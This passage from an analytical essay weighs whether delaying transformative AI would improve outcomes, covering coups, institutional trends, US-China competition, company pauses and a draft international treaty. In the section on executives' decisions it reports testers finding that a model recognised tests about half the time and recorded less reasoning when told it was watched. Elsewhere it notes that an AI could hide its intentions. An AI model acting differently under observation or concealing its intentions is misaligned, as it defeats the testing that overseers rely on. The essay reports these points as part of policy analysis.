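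The problems also differ in how much extra time would help. Most moral philosophers already agree that factory farming is wrong, as Dickens himself notes, yet it continues. Ten more years of argument might change little, while better technology for making meat without animals might end factory farming sooner.

Time looks much more useful for preventing coups, because people already know some of what to do. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) suggests requiring AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup, testing them for hidden loyalties, and buying military AI from more than one supplier. Legislators and engineers could do much of this in a few years, and it would be easier while governments still need the cooperation of human soldiers, officials and taxpayers. Protecting people's influence more generally is also easier before AI can replace them, because they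 have more power to bargain for lasting rights. But the leaders who would have to pass these rules may be the same people the rules are meant to restrain.

### Can the problems wait until after superintelligence?

Dickens says people cannot build superintelligence first and settle the remaining questions later. If they could, a pause would be less important. If the system has fixed values, its makers have to get those values right in advance. If it obeys its controllers and lets them change its goals, the first person to control it could use it to take over the world. Giving everyone access would prevent that but would let criminals and terrorists use it too.

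One reader suggested a third possibility, a system that would refuse to help anyone seize power but accept changes to its values through a legitimate process that needs the approval of many different groups. Dickens answered that nobody knows how to build such a system, and that a small error in the part its makers made unchangeable could be permanent. That is a good reason for caution, but it does not show that the design is impossible, and developing it would be a sensible use of a delay. The design would also need institutions that most people regarded as legitimate.

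Another reader argued that the problems reduce to a struggle for power over whose values a superintelligence has. The reader reasoned that a superintelligence that truly shared your values would treat animals and digital minds as you would want after careful thought. Dickens replied that people who want power are the most likely to win such a struggle. If he is right, more moral philosophy would do little good unless someone also changed who controlled the technology.

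### The long reflection

Toby Ord and MacAskill have suggested that humanity should settle its values before it does anything irreversible. According to the encyclopedia entry *Long reflection*, people would first reduce existential risk to an acceptable level, then spend a long time working out what is valuable before starting projects such as settling other star systems. *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea*, by the economist Robin Hanson (2021), collects proposed lengths ranging from Ord's "centuries (or more)" to MacAskill's suggestion of perhaps a million years.

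These periods are less extreme than they sound by the arithmetic of *Astronomical Waste*, since ten thousand years is only 0.001% of a billion-year future.

But supporters of a long reflection want it to begin once the world is safe, and by then people might already have the medicine that superintelligence could provide. Delaying transformative AI now would mean waiting in a dangerous world without that medicine. The arithmetic that makes the losses from a long reflection look small therefore does not apply to a delay, at least for anyone who gives weight to people alive now.

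Making the world safe would also probably require large, irreversible decisions about matters such as global government, the same decisions people were supposed to think about first. Hanson adds that many small, ordinary choices add up over a few decades to changes nobody could undo. Preventing such changes for centuries would take much stronger and more intrusive control than preventing nuclear war does.

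Hanson also doubts that the period would end. He thinks people would get used to a static world devoted to discussing values, and many would come to think it ideal. If ending it required a strong consensus, he warns, a small group could block the change forever, causing the lock-in that the plan was meant to avoid.

People might not use the time well even if it did end. Wei Dai, who writes about AI and philosophy, argues that most people have neither the ability nor the philosophical tradition to reflect on their values successfully. People also disagree about which arguments are good, and they often adopt moral views to gain status. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* suggests that stopping physical progress could also slow moral progress and make people less rational. If Europeans had begun such a reflection in 1700, they might have spent centuries refining their reasons for slavery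 and the subjection of women.

A shorter delay has a milder version of the same problem. People who spent five years writing permanent rules for digital minds would be relying on today's values and very little knowledge. Forethought proposes that major new laws and institutions expire unless people renew them. It cites Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network. Countries joined under interim agreements, began negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. Expiry dates would not improve anyone's judgment, but they would let later generations correct mistakes without first defeating everyone who benefited from them.

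### Facing the problems with AI's help

If people reflect badly on their own, they might do better with AI's help. It could find objections that a committee missed, forecast the effects of a law or explain a treaty to every citizen. Forethought suggests giving the public access to superintelligent advisers so that people can keep their share of political power. Philosophy and strategy may benefit especially, because progress in them depends mostly on thinking, whereas biologists have to wait for experiments.

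In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Tom Davidson of Forethought argued on these grounds for pausing later. He guessed that a pause could plausibly be ten times as useful once AI was good enough to help with these problems, and said he would prefer an international pause in two years to one now. Like Amodei, he sees little point in a pause as early as 2023.

If the world gets only one pause, and Davidson's guess is right, the later pause is the better choice if it is more than a tenth as likely to happen as the early one. In *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, Dickens (2026) gives several reasons to expect it to be less likely. Companies would have even more money at stake, and small groups could use the AI to continue the research in secret. But Dickens concedes that people who had lost their jobs to AI might demand a pause. His reasons don't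 show that a later pause would be ten times less likely.

Dai disputes the tenfold figure. Developers train AI most successfully where they have plenty of examples and can check answers quickly, as in mathematics and programming. They can't check answers in moral philosophy that way. AI might therefore speed up dangerous technology much more than good judgement. It could even make judgement worse by producing persuasive arguments for bad ideas or telling people that their bad ideas are good. Dai would use an early pause to work out how to make AI competent at philosophy, which could make a later pause more useful.

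Davidson replied that AI systems seem fairly good at philosophy and strategy so far. That is some evidence, but experts can more easily tell whether an AI reasons like a good student than whether it has improved on the best philosophers. Davidson also shares Bostrom's worry that a pause with no visible results could make the next one less likely. Dai's plan would therefore need a goal that people could recognise when they reached it, but "competent at philosophy" is hard to test.

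People who rely on AI advice could also end up letting AI decide. Dai describes philosophical debate as a tree of arguments, objections and replies that grows very quickly. AI could extend it far beyond what anyone has time to read, and people facing urgent decisions would be tempted to accept the AI's conclusion. Different systems might give different answers, depending on who owned them.

Leaders of AI companies say they do not want this. When Axios reported that some people at Anthropic favoured giving up some decisions to superintelligence, Amodei replied that turning over government to AI was a "terrible idea" (reproduced by thezvi). He wants AI to help citizens find common ground while humans make the political decisions. thezvi confirms that this matches Amodei's other public statements, but thinks most AI companies have no workable plan for keeping humans in charge and are only hoping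 that someone will find one.

People can get some of the benefit of AI without trusting it much. They can check whether its summary of their opinions is accurate, score its forecasts once the events have happened, and test a proposed law against cases they understand. They can't yet check an AI's conclusion about how many digital minds should exist. This favours using AI now for work that people can verify, and postponing irreversible decisions that depend on its moral judgement. Many such decisions could wait even if AI development continued. For example, a treaty could ban claims on other star systems for 50 years without delaying any new medicines.

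### How much credit a delay deserves

The benefits of a delay include only the improvements that would not happen without it. For the extra time to produce an improvement, someone has to do the work, the work has to succeed, and people in power have to act on it. Supporters of a pause often overstate its benefits by counting every problem it would leave time to work on.

The danger of AI-enabled coups can illustrate the calculation, using invented numbers. Suppose there is a 50% chance that legislators would use a five-year delay to write rules against such coups, a 40% chance that those rules would work, and a 50% chance that nobody would have passed effective rules in time without the delay. Multiplying these gives a 10% chance that the delay solves the problem. If solving it would raise value given survival from 10% to 15%, the delay would raise that value to 10.5% on average.

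That is an improvement of one-twentieth, about half of what the same five years added to the chance of survival in the earlier example. For factory farming, where the problem isn't a lack of knowledge, the chance might be 1% instead of 10%. For moral error, nobody has a good basis for any number. A delay with a stated task, such as passing the rules against coups before development resumes, would deserve more credit because legislators would be more likely to do the work.

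The harm from delay should be estimated the same way. If a delay has a one-in-ten chance of entrenching a regime or a set of values that halves the value of the future, it lowers the expected value given survival by 5%, which cancels the whole gain from preventing coups.

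## Judging whether institutions will be better or worse after the wait

Waiting raises the value of the future given survival if institutions improve in the meantime and lowers it if they decay, so the direction of change matters more than their present quality. If we could score governance quality out of 100, a country that scores 30 and is gaining two points a year would have a reason to wait, while a country that scores 80 and is losing two points a year would have a reason not to.

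During the wait, each government or company can get better or worse, and a different one can take the lead. If p is the chance that an institution controls transformative AI when it arrives, and q is how well that institution would use it, the expected quality is the sum of p × q over all institutions. Suppose country A has a 90% chance of control and a quality score of 60, while country B has a 10% chance and a score of 20. The expected quality is 56. If A's score rises to 65 during a delay but B's chance of control rises to 30%, the expected quality falls to 51.5, although neither country has become worse.

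### Forethought's estimates for 2027, 2035 and 2045

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) estimates this change by comparing worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, assuming in each case that AI does not take over.

More time should help society adapt. Officials who have worked with AI for a decade will probably understand it better than officials do now, and researchers will have had another eight to eighteen years to study the problems. Forethought also expects AI to improve more slowly after a late start, because a technology that took longer to build is probably harder to improve. Slower improvement would give governments more warning and more help from AI systems they could still control.

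On the other hand, a delay would probably give authoritarian states control of more of the future. The United States controls the supply of advanced chips, but China may be able to make its own by 2035. Forethought considers the two countries about equally likely to lead by 2045. A longer wait also adds to background risk.

Two Forethought researchers separately guessed the chance of clearing each of four hurdles on the way to a near-best future. Each cell of the table gives both guesses.

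| Hurdle | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tiny group takes extreme power | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| People with good enough values have power | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| They reflect well and combine their views well | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
| All four | 21% / 4.4% | 27% / 6.8% | 14% / 4.3% |

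By these guesses, the future is worth 30% to 50% more if the transition comes in 2035 than if it comes in 2027, and 55% to 90% more than if it comes in 2045. The first researcher's figures for 2045 multiply to 16%, not 14%, which would reduce the 90% to about 75%.

Forethought calls this a rough research note. The two researchers differ more than threefold in their estimates of the chance that people with good enough values would have power, though both think 2035 is the best of the three dates. If the improvement came at a steady rate, a five-year delay from 2027 would raise value given survival by between 17% and 31%. In the earlier example, five slower years raised the chance of survival by only about a tenth.

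A deliberate delay would probably achieve less than that. In Forethought's later scenarios, AI arrives late partly because it is hard to build, and that difficulty also slows its later progress. A pause would not make AI harder to build, and if chips piled up in the meantime, progress afterwards could be unusually fast. Part of the benefit would remain, because officials would gain experience with existing AI and researchers would have more years to work.

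### Does a richer world buy more safety?

Economic growth is one reason to expect institutions to improve. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains a model that Leopold Aschenbrenner published in 2020. Inventors in the model can work on ordinary technology, which raises consumption, or on technology that makes life safer. As in Jones's model, people value life more relative to consumption when they get richer, so society moves more inventors into safety. There are some signs of this in the real economy, where health care takes a growing share of spending and research on alternative energy has risen sharply.

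In Aschenbrenner's model, a larger economy is more dangerous each year. Faster growth therefore raises the yearly risk, but it shortens the time until society is rich enough to spend heavily on safety. Suppose the dangerous period would last 100 years at a risk of 0.1% a year, for a total risk of 9.5%. If faster growth cut the period to 50 years and raised the yearly risk to 0.15%, the total would fall to 7.2%. If it raised the yearly risk to 0.25% instead, the total would be 11.8%. Aschenbrenner has since worked on the model with Philip Trammell, in a 2026 working paper that *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* cites.

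In the model, people become rich first and then spend money on safety. Transformative AI may produce faster growth than anything before it, but it would bring the danger at the same time as the wealth, so nobody could spend the new wealth on making the launch safer. The model therefore gives a reason to speed up growth from other sources, including existing AI, while the most dangerous systems wait. It supports hurrying transformative AI only if AI would remove more background risk than the earlier launch would add.

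The world would not get much richer during a short delay either. At 2% growth a year, incomes rise by 10% in five years and take 35 years to double.

Rich societies have so far spent almost nothing on AI safety as a share of their economies. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) estimates that a government acting for everyone's benefit would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid existential risk from AI, even at the lowest risk estimates among AI experts. That figure assumes the spending would remove the risk completely, which no budget could guarantee, so it is not a sensible spending target. But the gap is far too large for a 10% rise in income to close. Thorstad's objection, that each country would prefer others to pay for safety, may explain more of the gap than a lack of money does.

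### Building capacity before anyone needs it

Governments could also prepare deliberately. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock want them to build the ability to regulate AI even though no one yet knows which rules will be necessary. Governments would require companies to report on their most advanced models, protect employees who reveal dangers, build teams that can test models before release, and share information with close allies. They would also publish voluntary security standards to help companies protect their models from theft. These measures would cost taxpayers money but put little burden on companies.

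Winter and Bullock stress that such preparations take a long time, so a government that waits until the dangers are unmistakable will probably start too late. If a government needed three years to recruit and train good testers and began in 2027, it would be about a third ready for a launch in 2028 and fully ready for one in 2030. Delaying the launch by those two years would not help if the government hired nobody.

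In June, Amodei worried in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that governments' early actions were at least a year behind AI's progress. He noted that Congress may take several years to act, and that AI can change beyond recognition in that time. A one-year pause could let policy catch up once, but policy would fall behind again unless the government had also learned to act faster.

A government can become more capable without becoming more accountable. Winter and Bullock want regulators to have the power to update legal definitions faster than Congress can amend a law. They need this power because AI changes quickly, but a dishonest regulator could redefine "frontier model" to catch a company that had offended the president. Amodei would let the government block dangerous models, but only for four specific risks and with protections against political favouritism, which would make abuse harder.

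### The argument that this is the best chance

Others expect conditions to get worse. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that AI progress depends on better chips and rapidly growing investment. Chips improve slowly over the long run, but investment depends on momentum and market sentiment. A pause would probably drive investors away, and restarting would be difficult. Pausing now therefore looks like a mistake to wolajacy, who considers never building superintelligence worse than even a moderate existential risk.

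Even if this is right about investors, it shows only that a pause might last longer than planned. A ten-year slump would lead to many deaths that AI medicine could have prevented, but the institutions in charge afterward might be better than today's.

Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks the risk of a stop lasting an extremely long time is low. She compares the worry to a person on fire refusing water in case they can never get warm again. She argues that people will not forget about superintelligence if it is as valuable as its supporters believe. She also objects that the argument for worrying treats present society as much more able to act than any later one. Her reply works well against the concern that people will lose interest, but less well against the separate danger of a ban that officials have reasons to keep.

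A more serious worry is that the present world order may fail within decades. Countries might agree to wait, and then a war or an economic collapse could destroy the governments that made the agreement. Their successors might then race to build AI with no agreement. In that case, it would have been better to build AI while stable governments existed.

How much this matters depends on the length of the delay. Suppose the chance of such a collapse is 1% a year, and a future after one would be worth half as much. A five-year delay then lowers value given survival by about 2.5%, and a 50-year delay lowers it by about 20%. The second figure may be too high, because countries that could keep an agreement for 50 years would probably also be better than today's countries at avoiding war. Even so, the risk of collapse is a much better argument against waiting for generations than against waiting a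 few years.

### What has happened to democracy

The recent record gives little reason to expect institutions to improve by default. The V-Dem Institute in Gothenburg rates countries' democratic institutions with the help of more than 4,200 scholars and other experts. Its *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. It finds that 44 countries were becoming less democratic and 18 more democratic, compared with 12 and 27 in 2005.

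The size of the decline depends on how we average the countries. On V-Dem's index of liberal democracy, which runs from 0 to 1, the unweighted average is 10% below its 2012 peak. The average weighted by population has fallen 30% since 2003, and the average weighted by the size of countries' economies has fallen more than 36% since 2000. The economy-weighted average matters most here, because large economies are the most likely to control transformative AI. If it kept falling at the same average rate, it would drop another 8% or 9% in five years.

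Counts of people living in democracies can exaggerate how much institutions have changed. Our World in Data reports that the number of people with democratic rights fell from 3.9 billion in 2016 to 2.2 billion in 2025. India, with 1.4 billion people, accounts for most of the drop. When a large country slips just below the line between democracy and autocracy, its whole population is reclassified, even if little else changed that year.

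The decline in the United States matters more for AI. For the first time in over 50 years, V-Dem does not class the country as a liberal democracy. Its measure of how well the legislature restrains the president fell by a third in 2025, to its lowest level in more than a century. That restraint would be especially important if a president controlled superintelligence. V-Dem's measures of American elections remained stable, so voters can still replace the people in charge.

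Countries can also recover. Ten of the 18 countries that were becoming more democratic were reversing a recent decline, and about 70% of autocracies that begin to democratise succeed. According to Re: Russia, V-Dem's founding director, Staffan Lindberg, says the current decline is much slower than those of the twentieth century and usually less violent.

V-Dem's index measures accountability much better than competence, and a country can have excellent AI testers while its democracy weakens. But anyone who expects governments to be more accountable after a five-year delay needs a reason to think that a decline of more than two decades will reverse.

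### Whether China would catch up

Delay could also change which country controls transformative AI. Forethought's first researcher estimated each country's chance of gaining a decisive lead, meaning one so large that no rival could resist it, and the chance that a tiny group would then take extreme power.

| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States gains a decisive lead | 85% | 55% | 35% |
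| If so, a tiny group takes power | 22% | 10% | 7% |
| China gains a decisive lead | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| If so, a tiny group takes power | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Multiplying these figures shows why waiting until 2035 looks better than launching in 2027. The risk from an American seizure of power falls from about 19% to 5.5%, while the risk from a Chinese one rises from 5% to 15%. Most of the drop in the American risk comes from assuming that slower AI progress and better preparation would make a coup harder.

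If the chance of a coup after an American victory stayed at 22%, waiting until 2035 would raise the value of the future by about 19% instead of 30%. If people's values and their ability to reflect also did not improve, waiting would lower it by about 5%. Waiting can therefore lose its whole benefit even if American institutions get no worse, because China's chance of winning would still grow.

Chinese developers have not been catching up steadily. According to the research group Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, though the gap has ranged from four to 14 months. By Epoch's measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 23 October 2026, was about six months behind.

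The gap may now be growing. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reports that it could reach nine months. The United States has made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips elsewhere in Asia, and American developers have strengthened their defences against distillation (training a model on another model's answers).

Epoch's estimate is more useful for deciding how long the United States could wait than the figures in the Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026), which give the opposite impression. Epoch's estimate combines results from many tests and measures the gap in time. The Business Times reports a Bloomberg Intelligence finding from October that the best Chinese models were only 3% behind, compared with 15% earlier in the year. The 3% figure compares scores on a single test, where a DeepSeek model scored 81.1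 and the best Anthropic model 83.4. When both scores are high, a small difference can represent months of progress.

American companies could probably slow down for about a month without risking their lead over China, as Abu Baker (2026) argues in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*. A year would be much riskier if Chinese developers continued at full speed. If both countries stopped, China could not catch up by training better models, but it could use the time to build chip factories. We cannot infer from three years of data on models how quickly it would succeed, and Forethought's estimates for 2035 and 2045 depend heavily on that.

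Some American officials and analysts want a larger lead over China before they would accept a slowdown. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian, a scholar at the research organisation GovAI, reports asking people in Washington how large that lead should be and getting no clear answer. Qian thinks fear of China often comes from advantages that matter little for advanced AI. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and extra power cannot replace the advanced chips China lacks. Of 100 AI researchers from China who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.

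Without an agreed number for how large the lead must be, people can always say it is too small, and the United States could improve its position for years without ever using it to slow down.

### How Washington handled AI in 2026

The American government's recent conduct is some evidence of how it would handle more powerful AI. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it imposed no licensing requirement. Amodei welcomed it as a step towards a greater role for government, though he wanted binding rules.

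On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict the sale of technology to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) treats these interventions as a licensing system in practice.

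This shows that the government can act quickly, since it didn't wait for Congress to pass a law before stopping a leading company from offering its best models. Shapira, in *Why I'm Happy the Government BANNED Claude Fable*, welcomed the action because it proved that a government can pause AI, although he thought officials had bad motives and carried it out like a "clown show". Prakash Narayanan, who interviewed him, worried that such unstructured regulation looks selective and vengeful.

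Both reactions are reasonable. A government needs to be able to stop a company quickly in an emergency, but export controls let officials single out one company under rules meant for another purpose.

We can learn less about competence from the action. Anthropic's models were back after 19 days, but outsiders can't easily judge whether officials had found a serious danger and seen it fixed, or had made a mistake. In November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that the administration would not disclose details of how the voluntary system works. Officials have good reason to keep some test results secret, because those results could help attackers. They have much less reason to hide the standards a model must meet or how a company can appeal. A government that keeps those secret might be testing models very well,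 but voters and companies cannot check whether it is.

The new Congress could make the government more accountable. Democrats will have at least 250 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate, according to the podcast host Rob Wiblin. If every Democrat supported an AI bill, it would still need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that prevent a minority from blocking it. Overriding a presidential veto would take 11 Republican senators and 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin thinks getting 60 Senate votes is probably possible, but overriding a veto would be very hard for any law strong enough to slow the AI race.

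Congress could still do a lot without overriding a veto. Wiblin suggests attaching AI measures to bills the president can hardly refuse, such as the annual defence bill, and passing measures that both parties already support, such as better protection against the theft of models. Committees could also make company employees testify under oath about failed safety tests. An opposition Congress that did this would restore some of the restraint on the president, which V-Dem found had weakened in 2025. US institutions may therefore have started to improve since V-Dem collected its data, though it is too early to know.

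Stronger laws may not pass until after a disaster. Wiblin guesses that Congress will not have enough votes to overcome the president until AI does something at least as shocking as this year's hacks of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The government might then act much faster, but many legislators would know little about AI, and the public might be so angry that hurting AI companies became popular for its own sake. He wants people to draft good laws now, while there is time to think carefully. Winter and Bullock's preparations would help for the same reason.

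### Institutions outlast the people who run them

A common error is to judge institutions by whether we like the people currently running them. An American who distrusts President Trump may want to delay transformative AI until someone else is in office, and one who trusts him may want to launch it before he leaves. His term ends in January 2029, so a delay from 2027 to 2028 would not change who was president. A delay from 2028 to 2030 would, but nobody knows who will win the 2028 election. People who reason this way would also have to reverse their view of delay whenever the other party won.

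The next president will inherit the precedent of the June action and whatever testing system exists by then, so we should ask how well they would work under a leader we distrust. A testing agency with published standards, independent staff and a right of appeal would be hard for any president to misuse. A secret system that depends on officials' goodwill would be dangerous even if the current officials were excellent, because a later president could replace them.

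The same test applies to companies and other countries. Someone who trusts Amodei should ask what would make Anthropic keep its safety promises if he left. For China, the most important question is whether anyone could stop or remove any leader who misused superintelligence.

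## Judging the power that would enforce a delay

A delay of more than a few months needs an enforcer that can make companies or countries stop developing AI. If the enforcer is strong enough to stop development everywhere, it might keep that power after the danger has passed. If it is weak, only the developers willing to obey it would stop, while less careful ones carried on.

Tyranny is the more serious of these dangers. In the earlier example, five slower years cut launch risk from 20% to 11.8%. That delay would do more harm than good if the chance of the enforcer becoming a permanent tyranny as bad as extinction were above about 9%. The chance of the work moving to a careless developer with a 30% launch risk would have to be above about 45% to do the same. These figures depend on invented risks, but they show that even a small chance of permanent tyranny can cancel the benefit of a delay.

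Bostrom distinguishes three forms of pause, in which the decision belongs to a company, a government or a group of countries.

### A company that spends its lead

When a company pauses to use its lead for extra precautions, its executives make the decision, and the pause ends within a few months, once a competitor catches up. Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive, partly because it is unlikely to become permanent. If the danger is very clear, the competitor might also agree to stop, which would lengthen the pause.

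Competition makes such pauses rare. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* points out that every week a company holds back, its rivals can win customers, investors and researchers. In 2025 OpenAI changed its safety rules to let it relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards. The least careful company can therefore lower the standard for the others.

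Executives also decide what to do when safety tests are inconclusive. According to 80,000 Hours, the people who tested OpenAI's Astra found that it could recognise a test about half the time, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. They told OpenAI that they could not determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. OpenAI later withheld Astra's successor, so it is sometimes cautious, but in both cases the decision was made by the company that stood to profit from a release.

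A company can pause without inspectors, but outsiders need access to know that the pause is real and what the company is doing with its unreleased system. In the late pause that Bostrom recommends, only one company would have a system capable of becoming superintelligent. If its executives used that system to hack rivals or influence politicians during the pause, they would gain power that the pause was supposed to limit.

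### A national moratorium

A government can stop every company in its territory, including those that would never stop voluntarily. A legislature might pass a ban, or a president might use existing powers, as the US government did against Anthropic in June. At first, inspectors would need to watch only a few companies, because the largest training runs use thousands of expensive chips in a small number of data centres.

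The law could stay in force for decades, but it would stop delaying transformative AI once another country caught up. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that the nearest Chinese company might catch up about six months into an American pause. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to prevent superintelligence until someone knows how to build it safely.

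Exempting the military from a moratorium could do the most damage. Bostrom warns that it would push AI work out of civilian companies and into secret programmes, where people might put more effort into weapons and less into safety. It would also make a coup easier, because officials would have advanced AI while the public and the opposition did not. A moratorium with this exemption might therefore be worse than no moratorium, even if it delayed superintelligence by several years.

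A pause could also fail in less dramatic ways. It could cause a recession that makes people more hostile to one another, or make AI so divisive that legislators could no longer pass careful safety laws.

Bostrom thinks officials who impose a moratorium for practical reasons are more likely to lift it than politicians who win office by campaigning against AI. Constantin (2026) reports in *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI* that Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, thinks the American midterm elections gave politicians room to discuss a pause openly. If voters' anger makes a moratorium possible, that anger could also make the moratorium difficult to end.

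thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2* describes the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July that would create an emergency power to shut down AI systems. Enforcement would depend on one official, an under secretary of commerce appointed by the commerce secretary. If that person chose not to enforce the law, nobody else could, because the bill would also permanently prevent the states from acting. The official could therefore help a favoured company by not enforcing the law against it.

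A government could allow development once developers met a safety standard, instead of banning it. Bostrom says this might be better in theory, but he doubts that anyone could write a precise enough standard. The writer Matthew Barnett adds that strict rules can amount to a ban. Building nuclear power plants is legal in the United States, but nuclear capacity has hardly grown since 1990, partly because regulators could keep tightening the rules.

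### MIRI's draft treaty

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is a detailed example of an international prohibition. The United States and China would lead it, and other countries would join later. It would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, about a third of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 needed. People could keep using existing models, and treaty officials could permit larger runs for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars.

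An Executive Council, whose only members at first would be the United States and China, would make the main decisions by consensus. A technical body would do the daily work, and each council member could veto its decisions. The head of that body would serve a four-year term, renewable once, and could change some limits in an emergency. Any such change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

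Enforcement would rely mainly on controlling chips:

- Within 120 days, each country would move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to sites that inspectors can visit.
- Inspectors would monitor the few factories that make advanced chips, and anyone moving chips between sites would need approval.
- Any training run above 10^22 operations would need written permission from an American inspector and a Chinese inspector, both at the site.
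- Countries could request inspections at short notice, and would protect employees who reported violations.

Sixteen of these chips running at full speed would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. A small hidden cluster is therefore not much of a threat today, but it would become one if training methods improved. Scher and colleagues say the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of three each year. The table shows how long 16 chips would need to match what 10^24 operations can achieve today, at several rates of improvement.

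| Years after the treaty starts | Needs fall threefold a year | Needs fall 1.5-fold a year | Needs fall 1.2-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years |
| 2 | 12 weeks | 11 months | 17 months |
| 5 | 3 days | 3 months | 10 months |
| 10 | 18 minutes | 13 days | 4 months |

The draft would therefore restrict research too. The technical body would keep a list of approved training methods, and governments would interview researchers to check that they were not working on banned topics. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to such research. Watching that many people is possible but far more intrusive than counting chips. Scher and colleagues say they dislike restricting research but see no other way to make the ban last.

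The draft treaty would also let countries respond to an attempt to build superintelligence with sanctions and, if nothing else worked, with limited cyberattacks or military strikes, according to MIRI's 2026 summary. The council would review whether a strike was necessary and proportionate. But the council would act by consensus, so a member that ordered an unjustified strike could block any finding against itself.

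These rules protect the United States and China from each other better than they protect anyone else. Each has a veto, so neither could use the technical body against the other. But together they would have great power over other countries, which would have no vote on the council at first and would lose access to advanced chips if they refused to join.

The draft sensibly assumes that the two governments distrust each other, but also that both want the ban. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will does not exist yet. In the United States, ratification takes two-thirds of the Senate, so a treaty would need votes from both parties. Jeremie Harris, whose company wrote an assessment of catastrophic AI risk commissioned by the US government, calls a treaty a non-starter for this reason. Interviewed by Shapira in *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, he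 predicts that the two presidents will negotiate directly after an AI accident that kills people. He adds that nobody yet has the technology to confirm with confidence that China has stopped.

Such a deal could come much faster than a treaty. But leaders reacting to a disaster might not decide how the pause should end, and either leader's successor could abandon it.

### Why a ban might never end

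In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), Barnett put the chance of a very long ban at 10% to 50%. He meant legal restrictions with no fixed end date that hold back advanced AI for more than ten years. His estimate covers both bans that governments intend to be long and short pauses that they extend, so it is not the chance that a two-year pause would become permanent.

Past moratoriums have differed in how long their restrictions lasted. Scientists and governments soon lifted the 1974 moratorium on combining DNA from different organisms and the 2014 moratorium on making viruses more dangerous for research. But the 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests above ground led to a treaty that is still in force, and bans on human cloning have also lasted. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Germany began a three-month suspension of part of its nuclear programme, which became part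 of a plan to close every nuclear plant.

Other countries kept their nuclear plants, so Germans could see what they were giving up. If the whole world banned advanced AI, nobody could point to a country that had built it safely and become rich.

Bostrom suggests how a ban could continue without anyone deciding to make it permanent. Officials could sincerely intend to launch and keep putting it off, like a swimmer at the edge of cold water. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, each group may prefer to leave the risk to its successors. Competition would normally end this procrastination, but a single world authority would have no competitors.

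Barnett expects two further obstacles. If the law demands proof that a system is safe, developers may never be able to provide it, because an AI could hide its intentions. And the longer the ban lasted, the more people would fear a sudden jump in AI progress when it ended.

As described earlier, Grace replies that people will not give up something as valuable as superintelligence forever. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* similarly predicts that people will want to resume once they have good reason to trust the AI systems. Both are probably right that many people would want to resume. But under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would both have to agree to end the ban.

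The unanimity rule is meant to reassure every member, but it also lets any one of them keep the ban in place. Suppose the members consider ending the ban only at the treaty's reviews, which happen every three years, and each has an independent 50% chance of wanting to end it at any given review. Two members would then take 12 years on average to agree. If the council grew to five members, the average would rise to 96 years. Real governments influence one another, so the actual wait would probably be shorter.

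A country could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but during those months the other countries could make sure that it did not keep the means to build superintelligence. This rule protects well against a country that leaves in order to race ahead, but it also holds back a country that leaves because the ban is no longer needed.

An expiry date would have the opposite weakness. If the treaty ended after ten years unless both countries renewed it, either could end it by refusing to renew, even if superintelligence was still very dangerous. One compromise would be to let the limit on training rise slowly after the tenth year unless both countries voted to hold it down. Developers would then encounter new AI abilities gradually, which would prevent the sudden jump that Barnett fears.

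Requiring proof of safety would be a mistake even if nobody wanted a permanent ban. In the earlier calculation on the impersonal view, the best time to launch was when launch risk had fallen to just under 1%, because background risk made further waiting worse. A ban that ends only when launch risk reaches zero would continue long past that point.

### Whether enforcement would lead to tyranny

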